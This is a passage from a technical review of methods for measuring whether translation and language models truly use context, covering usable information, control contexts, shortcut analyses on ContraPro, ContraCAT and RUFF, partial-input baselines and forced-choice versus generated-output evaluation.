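Only 7.5 per cent of the improvements were visibly connected to the context. The researchers did not inspect the sentences that got worse, so we can't tell how many of the unexplained improvements were ordinary variation between two models. Their other experiment, which was more informative, changed the rate of dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training. When they raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the sentence-level model overtook the context-aware one, scoring 33.7 against 33.5 for Italian and 32.3 against 32.0 for German. The sentence-level model was also slightly ahead, by 40.2 to 39.9, when they trained it on much more data.

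Li and colleagues changed what the context encoder received, in training as well as in testing. It got the preceding sentence, a string of random words, or the same fixed sentence every time. The BLEU scores for one of their two architectures were:

| Input to the context encoder | Chinese–English, dropout 0.1 | Chinese–English, dropout 0.3 | English–German, dropout 0.1 | English–German, dropout 0.3 |
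|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sentence-level model) | 18.0 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Preceding sentence | 19.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Random words | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| Fixed sentence | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 30.8 |

Using random words as context worked about as well as using the real preceding sentence. Stronger dropout removed most of the advantage for Chinese–English, but less of it for English–German. The English–German model trained on real context also scored 31.0 when the researchers disconnected the context encoder for the test, so the improvement must have been in the rest of the network. With the other architecture, replacing the context with numerical noise gave 30.9, compared with 30.7 for the preceding sentence. The advantage of noise and of random words shrank as the training data grew from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs.

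*A Case Study on Context Encoding* reports a later test with about 2.2 million training pairs. One model trained with the two preceding sentences and another with two random sentences, and both received the true preceding sentences on ContraPro. Each chose the correct pronoun in 46 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that even random context teaches a model about discourse and that the encoder may not be a noise generator. But a model can reach 46 per cent on ContraPro without any context. When the noun that the pronoun refers to was in an earlier sentence, the two models scored 39 and 40 per cent, no better than the context-free baseline of Müller and colleagues. The simplest reading is that neither model used the preceding sentences, which is compatible with the noise account.

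These findings come mostly from small models with a separate context encoder, and they don't apply to every design. Mohammed and Niculae's concatenation model, for example, did much worse with random tokens than with real context. But the findings do show why a separately trained baseline is risky. Noise in training improves the whole model, and that improvement looks like a gain from context when the model is compared with such a baseline. If the same model produces both scores, as in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, the improvement affects both and should largely cancel.

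### Usable information

Another response to the error terms is to make them part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. By Shannon's definition, an intercepted message has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. They therefore fix a family of models *V*, for example all the models that a given network could become through training, and ask how much its best member improves when it can see the context:

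$$I_V(C \to Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(y)\right] - \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(y \mid C)\right]$$

Here *inf* is the lowest cross-entropy any member of the family can reach. In translation, the source would go into both terms. If the family includes every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise the result can be smaller. Decrypting the message then increases it, whereas no processing can increase Shannon information.

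Xu and colleagues also require that the family let a model ignore its input. If any member can make a prediction, the family must include a member that makes the same prediction for every input. The best model with context is then at least as good as the best one without, so usable information is never negative. CXMI, which scores one particular model, can be negative.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a pointwise version for single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty inputs, then subtract the second copy's log-probability for the correct answer from the first's. CXMI, by contrast, requires a single model for both conditions. Because the second copy is trained on empty inputs, the missing context doesn't put it at an unfair disadvantage, but differences between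 the two training runs can affect the result.

Pointwise values and estimates of the average can both be negative. One cause is overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through the data and found that the estimated information fell to its lowest point by the end, while accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models assigned lower probability to correct answers that they still ranked first, so *D<sub>B</sub>* in the decomposition had grown.

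*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", meaning that it depends on who is using it. It also includes anything a model can exploit, including shortcuts. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. We can think of the hypothesis as the source and the premise as its context. For the model BERT, the two sentences together supplied between 1.06 and 1.31 bits about the answer, depending on which answer was correct. The hypothesis alone supplied 0.55 to 0.59 bits, so roughly half of the total required no context.

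Part of an information gain can come from using the context without much inference. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) deleted every word that did not appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. T5 still got 0.289 bits from the remaining words, compared with 0.969 bits from the full text. A model has to see the premise to know which words overlap, so its information gain from the premise would include this shortcut.

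If a researcher suspects a shortcut, a conditional version of the measure can subtract its contribution. Both models receive the suspected feature and only one receives the full input, so the difference between them is what the input adds beyond that feature. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Fifty offensive words supplied 0.490 of the 0.724 bits that BERT could use. The words still supplied 0.482 bits after conditioning on whether the tweet was positive, neutral or negative, so general sentiment explained little of their contribution. The same method would show how much a context adds beyond its topic, if the researcher can express the topic as an input.

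### Topic, names and word order

For ordinary text, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured what kind of context the gain depends on. They trained language models with the architecture of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. One model saw 512 extra tokens of preceding text, one saw none, and the others saw those 512 tokens in some damaged form. The table shows how much of the usable information in the extra tokens each kind of damage removed, first for the 256 tokens that follow and then for the 256 after those:

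| Change to the extra tokens | Loss, nearer text | Loss, more distant text |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences put in random order | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Replaced by the 512 tokens before them in the source text | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling the words within each group of three preserved 86 per cent of the information in the nearer text, even though it can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Keeping only the nouns preserved 80 per cent. Earlier text, generally on the same topic, provided 45 per cent as much information as the true context. Much of an average gain therefore comes from knowing which subjects, names and words the text uses. The models may still have connected pronouns with nouns, but pronouns are too rare for this to affect the average much.

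Models given only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the more distant text predicted better than models given all of it. Deleting words can't add information, and O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter context reduced overfitting. If they are right, this is an observed case of a large *D<sub>B</sub>* hiding some of the information in the context.

### Choosing a control context

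Replacing the true context *C* with a control *C′* avoids the context-free condition altogether. When we subtract one gain from the other, the score without context drops out:

$$g_C(y) - g_{C'}(y) = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid x, C')$$

What the difference means depends on how closely the control resembles the true context. For the bat sentence, whose reference scores −12.5 bits with the true context, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

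| Control | Score of the reference | Advantage of the true context | Explanation that the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −14.0 | 1.5 | The model expected this translation anyway |
| Random words | −17.0 | 4.5 | Any additional input of this length would help |
| Another document | −13.8 | 1.3 | Fluent text in a familiar format would help |
| Another text on the same topic | −13.2 | 0.7 | Topic, register and common vocabulary account for the gain |
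| True context with "bat" changed to "moth" | −14.7 | 2.2 | Anything except the changed noun accounts for the gain |

The controls become stricter from top to bottom, but the advantage doesn't shrink steadily. Random words make the advantage look large because the model wasn't trained on such input. O'Connor and Andreas found the same problem when they deleted all but certain kinds of words from the context. Doing this only at test time made predictions much worse, although models trained on such contexts lost little. Random words can show that a model ignores its context, but if the model does react, the size of the reaction is a poor measure of how well it uses real text.

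A document from the same collection is a fairer control for format and style, and one on the same topic also controls for most of the vocabulary. In the invented example, the same-topic control reduces the gain from 1.5 bits to 0.7 bits, which is the part due to whatever is specific to the true context.

The edited context isolates one fact. The German word for moth, *Falter*, is masculine, so the correct pronoun changes from *Sie* to *Er* while nearly everything else stays the same. Because the edited context supports a different answer, the advantage is larger than with a neutral text on the same topic, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The editor must also change articles and adjectives that still show the old gender. Someone must also know beforehand which fact matters, which isn't necessary for an ordinary information gain.

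### When the output changes but the reference gains nothing

All of these comparisons score the reference. A context can also change the model's predictions a great deal without affecting the reference at all. Suppose *sie* is correct and the context has this effect:

| | *es* | *sie* | *er* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| With context | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The gain of the reference is zero, but the model has switched from one wrong pronoun to another. The KL divergence between its two distributions registers the change:

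$$D_{KL} = \sum_y P(y \mid x, C) \log \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid x)} = 0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.70} + 0.72 \ln \frac{0.72}{0.12} \approx 1.10 \text{ nats}$$

The decomposition used KL divergence to compare a model with the truth. Here it compares two distributions from the same model, so the calculation needs no reference. The information gain can also be large when the divergence is small. If a context raises a rare correct word from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales all other words down equally, the reference gains 4.6 nats, but the divergence is only about 0.04.

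The divergence describes one context. To describe how much a model's output depends on its context in general, we can take several contexts for the same source and calculate the mutual information between context and output under the model. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. (Persuasion and susceptibility scores apply these two quantities to question answering.)

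Suppose two contexts are equally likely, one with the bat and one with the moth. A good model gives *es*, *sie* and *er* probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 after the bat and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 after the moth. The averaged prediction is 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, with an entropy of 1.10 nats. Each single prediction has an entropy of 0.90 nats, so the mutual information is 0.20 nats. A model that reverses the genders, swapping the probabilities of *sie* and *er* in each context, also has a mutual information of 0.20 nats. Relative to the averaged prediction, however, the correct pronoun's log-probability rises by 0.54 nats in the good model and falls by 1.25 nats in the other.

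*ML-PWS* makes the same distinction for experimental data. Scoring real responses gives a lower bound on the information in the real system, while scoring responses sampled from the model gives the information in the model, and the two may differ.

*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Shim, 2025) gives the entropies needed for such a calculation, although it reports their ratio rather than their difference. The contexts were 1,000 overlapping stretches from the beginning of a book, and the output was the next token. For Llama 3.3 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the difference is 1.8 bits with three tokens of context and 7.6 bits with 600. With the longer context, only 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the next token remained. Shim suspects that the model had memorised the book, in which case the context mainly helped it identify which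 passage to reproduce.

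## Can a model pass a contrastive test by a shortcut?

A model can pass a contrastive item by using a shortcut instead of making the intended inference. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in pronoun translation. They edited ContraPro's items and then wrote new ones that test each inference separately.

### Editing the preceding sentence

They trained a concatenation model, which received the preceding sentence in both languages, on about 16.7 million examples from film subtitles. It scored 75.4 per cent on ContraPro, a very strong result at the time, largely because ContraPro also comes from subtitles. They then edited the preceding sentence in three ways. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

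| Edit | Items | Before | After | Sentence-level baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put "it is true:" in front | 12,000 | 75 | 64 | 46 |
| Give the antecedent a possessor, such as "Maria's" | 3,838 | 73 | 58 | 23 |
| Swap the German antecedent for a synonym of another gender | 1,531 | 70 | 64 | 27 |

The antecedent is the noun that a pronoun refers to. Adding "it is true" doesn't introduce a new antecedent, because this "it" doesn't stand for any noun, so the correct pronoun stays the same. Adding a possessor shouldn't change the pronoun either. In "the doctor's voice", the antecedent is still the voice, since English doesn't use "it" for a doctor. But the German version puts the possessor after the noun (with *von*, "of"), closer to the pronoun, so a model that takes the gender of the nearest noun would choose the wrong pronoun.

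The synonym swap is the only edit that changes the correct answer. If *der Vorhang* becomes *die Gardine*, the English sentence still contains "curtain", but the German pronoun has to change from *er* to *sie*.

How much the score fell depended on details with no bearing on gender. The "it is true" edit lowered accuracy to 63.5 per cent, or to 55.2 per cent with quotation marks around the original sentence. Adding "and it is true" at the end gave 65.1 per cent, but "and that is true" gave 70.4. German would normally use *es* for "it" and *das* for "that", so part of the drop may come from the model repeating an *es* it has just read. "The company's" might reasonably confuse a model, because "it" can refer to a company, but "Maria's" lowered accuracy more, to 58.3 per cent compared with 63.0.

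However, the model still scored above the context-free baseline after every edit. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the model does use context to resolve pronouns, but probably by brittle rules.

The synonym items are the best support for this view because the context-aware model often got both versions of an item right, which the baseline can't do. The baseline's input doesn't include the swapped word, so it chooses the same pronoun in both versions even though the correct one changes. This also means that its accuracy on the edited items may not be 27 per cent, so the support doesn't come from comparing 64 with 27. In a manual check of 100 edited items, the context-aware model had gone from right to wrong on 14, which suggests that it got about 56 per cent right in both versions. That sample is small, but the model's accuracies of 69.8 and 64.1 per cent alone imply that it got at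 least 34 per cent right in both.

### Testing one inference at a time

The edits don't show which rules the model follows, so Stojanovski and colleagues built templates from lists of animals, professions, foods and drinks. Each template isolates one step of the idealised system described earlier, which lists the possible antecedents, chooses one and then gives the pronoun that antecedent's gender. When a template has two possible antecedents, their German genders differ, so the pronoun shows which one the model chose.

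| What the template tests | Example | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the noun | I saw a cat. It was big. | 23% | 94% |
| Excluding a human | The cat and the actor were happy. However it was happier. | 44% | 44% |
| World knowledge | The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry. | 32% | 56% |
| Overlap between clauses | The cat ate the apple and the dog drank the water. It ate the apple quickly. | 33% | 47% |
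| Reference to an event | The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise. | 100% | 96% |
| No reference at all | The cat ate the sausage. It was raining. | 100% | 100% |

The model had learned the gender of nouns. When the preceding sentence contained only one noun, the model chose the matching pronoun for 94 per cent of 2,051 nouns.

The model chose *es* in every item of that template, whatever the animal's gender, so it had not learned to exclude people. The 44 per cent is the share of items in which *es* is correct, since 140 of the 320 possible pairs of animal and profession contain a neuter animal.

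There is little sign that the model could choose between two nouns. It scored 56 per cent on world knowledge and 47 per cent on overlap, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When only the verb was repeated, the model got 64.1 per cent right if the verb came from the first clause but 39.0 per cent if it came from the second, which suggests a bias towards the first clause. Repeating the object as well didn't help.

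The correct pronoun for events and weather is always *es*, and the baseline scored 100 per cent on them without seeing the preceding sentence, so the model's near-perfect scores there aren't evidence of understanding. The model had learned the last step, from noun to gender, along with a strong default to *es*. The percentages may not hold for ordinary text, because the test used short, artificial sentences and a single model from 2020, but the same model had scored 75 per cent on ContraPro.

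### A higher score without the inference

If the default to *es* causes many of the errors, weakening it should raise the score. Stojanovski and colleagues weakened it by changing the training data. They found examples in which "it" refers to a noun outside both the current and the preceding sentence, and added two copies of each, one for each of the other German pronouns. For example, the new data paired "It is red", preceded by "I told you before", with *Er ist rot*, *Sie ist rot* and *Es ist rot*.

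None of these examples contains the noun that determines the gender, so a model can learn from them only that all three pronouns are plausible when the noun is missing, not how to find the noun. After fine-tuning on about 207,000 such examples, the model preferred *es* in 29 per cent of sentences like "She unlocked it", down from 92 per cent. Its ContraPro score rose from 75.4 to 85.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on the original examples without the altered copies added only 1.9 points.

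The log-odds identity explains how this is possible. With a smaller lead for *es* to overcome, the same relative gain from the context is enough to put *er* or *sie* ahead. The cost is lower accuracy on *es*, which counts for only a third of ContraPro. The last column estimates accuracy if *es*, *sie* and *er* occurred in the proportions of Müller and colleagues' training data (70, 18 and 12 per cent) and the accuracy for each pronoun stayed the same:

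| Model | *er* | *sie* | *es* | ContraPro | Natural proportions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 64.0% | 66.8% | 95.3% | 75.4% | 86% |
| Fix with a low learning rate | 73.9% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 81.3% | 88% |
| Fix with a higher learning rate | 88.2% | 90.6% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 81% |

By this estimate, the version with the best ContraPro score would make more pronoun errors in ordinary text than the model without the fix.

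The templates also show little progress on the inference itself. Accuracy on overlap rose from 47 to 51 per cent, and accuracy on world knowledge fell slightly, to 54. Accuracy on excluding a human rose from 44 to 71 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the weaker default. Accuracy on event references fell from 96 to 46 per cent, a drop that the ContraPro results did not show. The tool that picked the training examples had probably misclassified some events as nouns, so the fix taught the model to use *er* and *sie* for them.

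On the edited items, the improved model was more robust to added phrases (accuracy fell from 85 to 81 per cent) and possessors (from 95 to 85). But the synonym swap lowered its accuracy by 26 points, from 93 to 67 per cent, compared with six points before the improvement. This may be because the model infers the gender partly from the English noun and its usual German translation, which the swap makes misleading.

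### Distracting sentences and newer models

Language models have a similar weakness on a task that needs no translation. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 language model variants on RUFF, a set of over five million short texts. Each text introduces a person by occupation and pronoun, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The model must fill the gap in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns", choosing among "his", "her", "their" and the newer gender-neutral "xyr".

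Up to five sentences about somebody else, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early", can come in between. These sentences don't make the answer ambiguous, and two people who each filled in 600 items got 99.8 per cent right. One such sentence lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

Models that read from left to right, as current chatbots do, got steadily worse with more distractors. With five distractors, Llama-2 70B scored 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads in both directions, still scored 87 per cent. The most common error was to repeat the other person's pronoun. With more distractors, this accounted for up to almost 85 per cent of the left-to-right models' errors, excluding those with an ambiguous cause.

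Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that RUFF also has a shortcut. The first pronoun in the text is always correct, so a program that copied it would score 100 per cent without tracking which person each pronoun refers to. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

Studies from 2026 found the same weakness in somewhat newer models. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on a German version in which the answer doesn't depend on the context. In *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work weekends"), the feminine noun is enough to choose *sie*. The models were nearly perfect on *er* and *sie* when they saw only a sentence like this. With an introduction and zero to five distractors added, average accuracy fell to about 67 per cent for *er* and 63 for *sie*. When Llama 3.3 70B made an error, it repeated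 the distractor's pronoun 72 per cent of the time with one distractor and 84 per cent of the time with five.

Training models to reason step by step helps, but it hasn't solved the problem. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six open models with versions fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose on all six datasets, by an average of 31 per cent relative to the originals. But distractors still lowered accuracy, and most fine-tuned models scored only just above chance on the datasets where chance is a meaningful baseline. Part of the improvement came from following instructions better, because only one of the original models, Llama 3.3 70B, had been trained to do so. Its fine-tuned version was less accurate than the original on RUFF texts without a distractor.

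Evidence from inside the models also supports the view that they use context by a mixture of good and bad rules. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, copied parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked whether the chosen pronoun changed accordingly. They found traces of three rules operating side by side:

- Use the pronoun that the text has linked to this person.
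- Use the most recent pronoun.
- Use the pronoun that stereotypes associate with the occupation.

No single rule explained the behaviour of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models studied, but a combination of rules predicted 91 to 99.5 per cent of their choices. So a correct answer could come from the intended rule or from a shortcut that happened to give the same answer.

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the strongest models available in late 2026 still fail in this way.

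### Passing without the input

A partial-input baseline is a model deliberately given only part of the input. Examples include the context-free baseline and the classifiers that judge a pair of sentences from the hypothesis alone. If such a baseline does well, the part of the input it receives contains clues to the answer.

Tests that match images with captions are an extreme case. The image takes the place of the context, and the wrong captions take the place of the contrastive variants. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, examined ARO-Flickr, where the wrong captions are scrambled versions of the right one, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". A model only has to notice which caption is normal English:

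| What scores the captions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing among five captions | 20.0% |
| CLIP, a well-known image–text model, with the image | 60.0% |
| OPT, a language model that sees no image | 98.6% |
| BLIP, a model that describes images, with random noise as the image | 99.1% |
| BLIP with the real image | 99.5% |

The real image improved BLIP's accuracy by 0.4 points, so its 99.5 per cent accuracy is almost no evidence that it uses the image. CLIP's 60 per cent may reflect poor handling of word order more than poor image recognition.

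More recent benchmarks differ in how well models do without the images. *MMGist* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions about images without showing them the images. They answered 66.7 per cent correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 percentage points on the benchmark's basic questions.

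*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, points out that such a difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right without the image and 80 with it. The image may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 35 and spoiled 15. Both numbers are needed to tell whether the input sometimes misleads the model.

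### Subtracting the text-only score

Instead of comparing accuracies, we can remove the prior from each candidate's score. Lin and colleagues subtract a multiple of the caption's log-probability without the image:

$$\text{score}_\alpha(t) = \log P(t \mid i) - \alpha \log P(t)$$

Here *t* is the caption and *i* the image. They estimate *P(t)* by showing the model one to three images of random noise. With α = 0, the score is the ordinary log-probability, and with α = 1 it is the pointwise gain from the image. Suppose that people are posing in a kitchen and the candidates get these scores (the numbers are invented and in bits):

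| Caption | With the image | With noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are posing in a kitchen (correct) | −20 | −26 | 6 |
| People are cooking in a kitchen | −19 | −22 | 3 |

The cooking caption gets the higher ordinary score because people usually cook in kitchens. But the image adds twice as many bits to the correct caption's log-probability as to the cooking caption's, so subtracting the prior puts the correct caption first.

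The best value of α depends on how the test's makers chose the wrong captions. By Bayes' rule, *P(t | i)* is proportional to *P(i | t) P(t)*. If captions have different frequencies in the test than in the training data, but the images that fit a given caption look the same, we should replace the training frequency with the test frequency:

$$P_{test}(t \mid i) \propto P_{train}(t \mid i) \, \frac{P_{test}(t)}{P_{train}(t)}$$

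If the test has the same frequencies as the training data, the fraction is 1 and the ordinary score is best. If every candidate is equally likely to be correct whatever its wording, *P<sub>test</sub>(t)* is constant and the gain is the best score. Values of α between 0 and 1 cover the cases in between.

Lin and colleagues report these accuracies for BLIP, in per cent:

| Test | α = 0 | α = 1 | Tuned α |
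|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr (scrambled captions) | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, added details (plausible captions) | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Winoground (pairs of images and captions) | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| EqBen (pairs of images and captions) | 9.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Subtracting the whole prior more than halved accuracy on ARO-Flickr, where the prior alone can solve the test. This subtraction also tends to overrate rare texts such as scrambled captions, much as it did with very rare words in Sugiyama and Yoshinaga's English–Russian system. So the resulting 44.5 per cent doesn't measure only what BLIP gets from the image.

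The correction helped on Winoground and EqBen, where each item has two images and two captions, and a model gets credit only if it matches both correctly. A model that ignores the image scores zero, as with joint credit in the blocks by Bawden and colleagues. Random choices would score 25 per cent, so BLIP's 9.6 per cent on EqBen suggests that its prior often outweighed the image.

### When a partial-input baseline fails

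A low score without the context doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with SNLI, the dataset in which a model decides how a premise relates to a hypothesis. They add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination gives away the answer:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
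|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise contains A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise contains C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise contains E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three answers, so neither sentence's code word gives any information about the answer by itself. But a model that sees both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding either sentence.

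The original SNLI contains subtler patterns of this kind. A BERT classifier scored 70.1 per cent from the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 per cent, solving 15 per cent of the items that had seemed to require the full premise. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun doesn't justify answering "contradiction", but the classifier correctly gave that answer, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

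RUFF has the same gap. A context-free baseline would do badly because nothing in the task sentence alone determines the pronoun, but a model can solve every item by copying the first pronoun.

A successful baseline proves that a cue exists, but a model with the full input may not rely on it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) uses counterfactuals, or altered versions of an item, to test whether it does. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a single cue within a text and leaves the right answer where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. The paper also measures accuracy after the move, because a model may need the cue in its usual place even if its answers don't follow the cue to a new one.

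## Does preferring the right answer mean the model will write it?

Even a model that passes a contrastive item without a shortcut may get the pronoun wrong when it translates. The test is a forced choice: the model ranks the texts it receives, and the translation it would write may not be among them. Suppose we score a fourth version of the bat sentence that isn't in the test set (the numbers are invented and in bits):

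| Candidate | In the test set? | Score with the bat in the context |
|---|---|---|
| *Das könnte sich …* ("That could …") | no | −11.0 |
| *Sie könnte sich …* (reference) | yes | −12.5 |
| *Es könnte sich …* | yes | −14.9 |
| *Er könnte sich …* | yes | −16.6 |

The model passes because *Sie* scores higher than *Es* and *Er*, but it would write *Das* if it generated the translation itself. Müller and colleagues warned of this limitation when they published ContraPro. CXMI shares it because it also scores reference translations rather than the model's own output. The context can add 1.5 bits to the log-probability of the bat sentence even if the model would never write it.

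The model also sees human translations of the preceding sentences and the human translator's words up to the one it is scoring, neither of which it will have in real use. Müller and colleagues left open how much accuracy falls when the model has to translate the context too.

### Testing for errors that models don't make

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found that a forced choice can also make a model look worse than it is. They tested English–German translation systems for two errors they had good reason to think the systems don't make. One is replacing ordinary nouns with the vague word *Ding* ("thing"). The other is using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, as in *seit des Tags* instead of *seit dem Tag* ("since the day"). Both are rare in the training data and very rare in machine translations. For comparison,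 they tested two errors that translation systems are known to make, dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause.

Each item paired a human reference with a copy containing the error. The researchers tested three large Transformers and three small "distilled" models, each trained on a large model's translations instead of human ones. The distilled models preferred the correct version in only 94.7 per cent of the *Ding* items. They hardly ever write *Ding* for other nouns, so this score makes the error seem more common than it is in their translations.

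One item explains how this happens. The English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." A distilled model gave these scores, which are average log-probabilities per token:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's own translation: *Gestern Abend wollte der Ausschuss über die Ernennung abstimmen* | −0.09 |
| Human reference: *Gestern Abend wollte das Gremium über die Personalie abstimmen* | −3.61 |
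| Reference with the error: *Gestern Abend wollte das Gremium über die Ding abstimmen* | −2.34 |

The model's own translation is correct, but the model fails the item because the test compares two other sentences, neither of which it would write. The human translation uses *Personalie*, a good German word that the model gives a low probability, so the sentence scores even lower than the ungrammatical one with *die Ding*.

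Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a test set is from a model's own output by its distributional discrepancy:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s(\hat{y}_i) - \max\left(s(y_i), s(y'_i)\right) \right]$$

Here *s* is the score per token, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's own translation, and *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y′<sub>i</sub>* are the correct and incorrect versions in the test. For the committee sentence, the discrepancy is −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25. The measure is mainly meant for comparing test sets on one model, because scores from different models may not be comparable.

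To reduce the discrepancy, the researchers had four commercial systems translate the English sentences again and built new pairs from the results. For the committee sentence, Amazon Translate produced exactly the model's own translation, so the discrepancy fell to zero and the model passed. Across the four tests, the average discrepancy for distilled models fell from between 2.5 and 2.8 to between 0.7 and 1.1. Accuracy rose in every case (in per cent):

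| Error | Large models, human references | Large models, machine references | Distilled models, human references | Distilled models, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for another noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Genitive for dative | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The machine-written pairs removed most of the false alarms but still detected a real problem, missing clauses. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a model will write, and human-written ones for testing how robust it is to unusual text. They also advise against drawing conclusions about a model's knowledge from minimal pairs alone.

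None of their items requires context, and the recommendation would be hard to apply to ContraPro. In most cases, their procedure keeps a machine translation only if it agrees with the human translation on the tested word. Systems that default to *es* would seldom produce a usable *er* or *sie* unless the sentence itself makes the pronoun easy to guess. In their own study, the genitive test shrank from 3,404 items to 635 because machine translations tend to avoid the prepositions involved.

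### Letting the model translate

The more direct solution is to check the model's own translation. In Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's version of ContraPro, the model translates the English sentence with its context, and the item counts as correct if the output contains the reference's pronoun and neither of the wrong ones.

They compared large English–German systems that had learned from the same text but differed in which parts of it they saw as whole documents. Some of the text consisted of translations collected from the web. The rest was back-translated, meaning that the German was original and a machine had produced the English. *Evaluation and Large-scale Training for Contextual Machine Translation*, the version of the study published in 2024, reports both kinds of score for items whose noun is in an earlier sentence. (It checks only for the expected pronoun.)

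| Source of the multi-sentence training examples | Prefers the right pronoun | Writes the right pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences joined at random | 43.3% | 35.5% |
| Web translations | 75.1% | 37.0% |
| Web translations and back-translated text | 77.0% | 40.9% |
| Back-translated text | 80.8% | 66.8% |

All three systems that trained on real documents scored well on the contrastive test of context use, and they differed by less than six points. But in its own translations, the one that saw only web translations as documents wrote the right pronoun hardly more often than the system that had never seen a coherent document. On the French set, the bottom two systems were two points apart in the contrastive test (91.2 and 93.4 per cent) but 12 points apart in their own translations (56.2 and 68.5).

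The 2023 version breaks the results down by pronoun. When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the system with documents from both sources wrote *es* correctly in 94.3 per cent of cases, but *sie* in only 29.9 and *er* in 20.7. The system with back-translated documents scored 88.8 per cent for *es*, 64.7 for *sie* and 58.8 for *er*. So the first, weaker system mostly defaults to *es* when it translates, even though it usually prefers the right pronoun in a forced choice.

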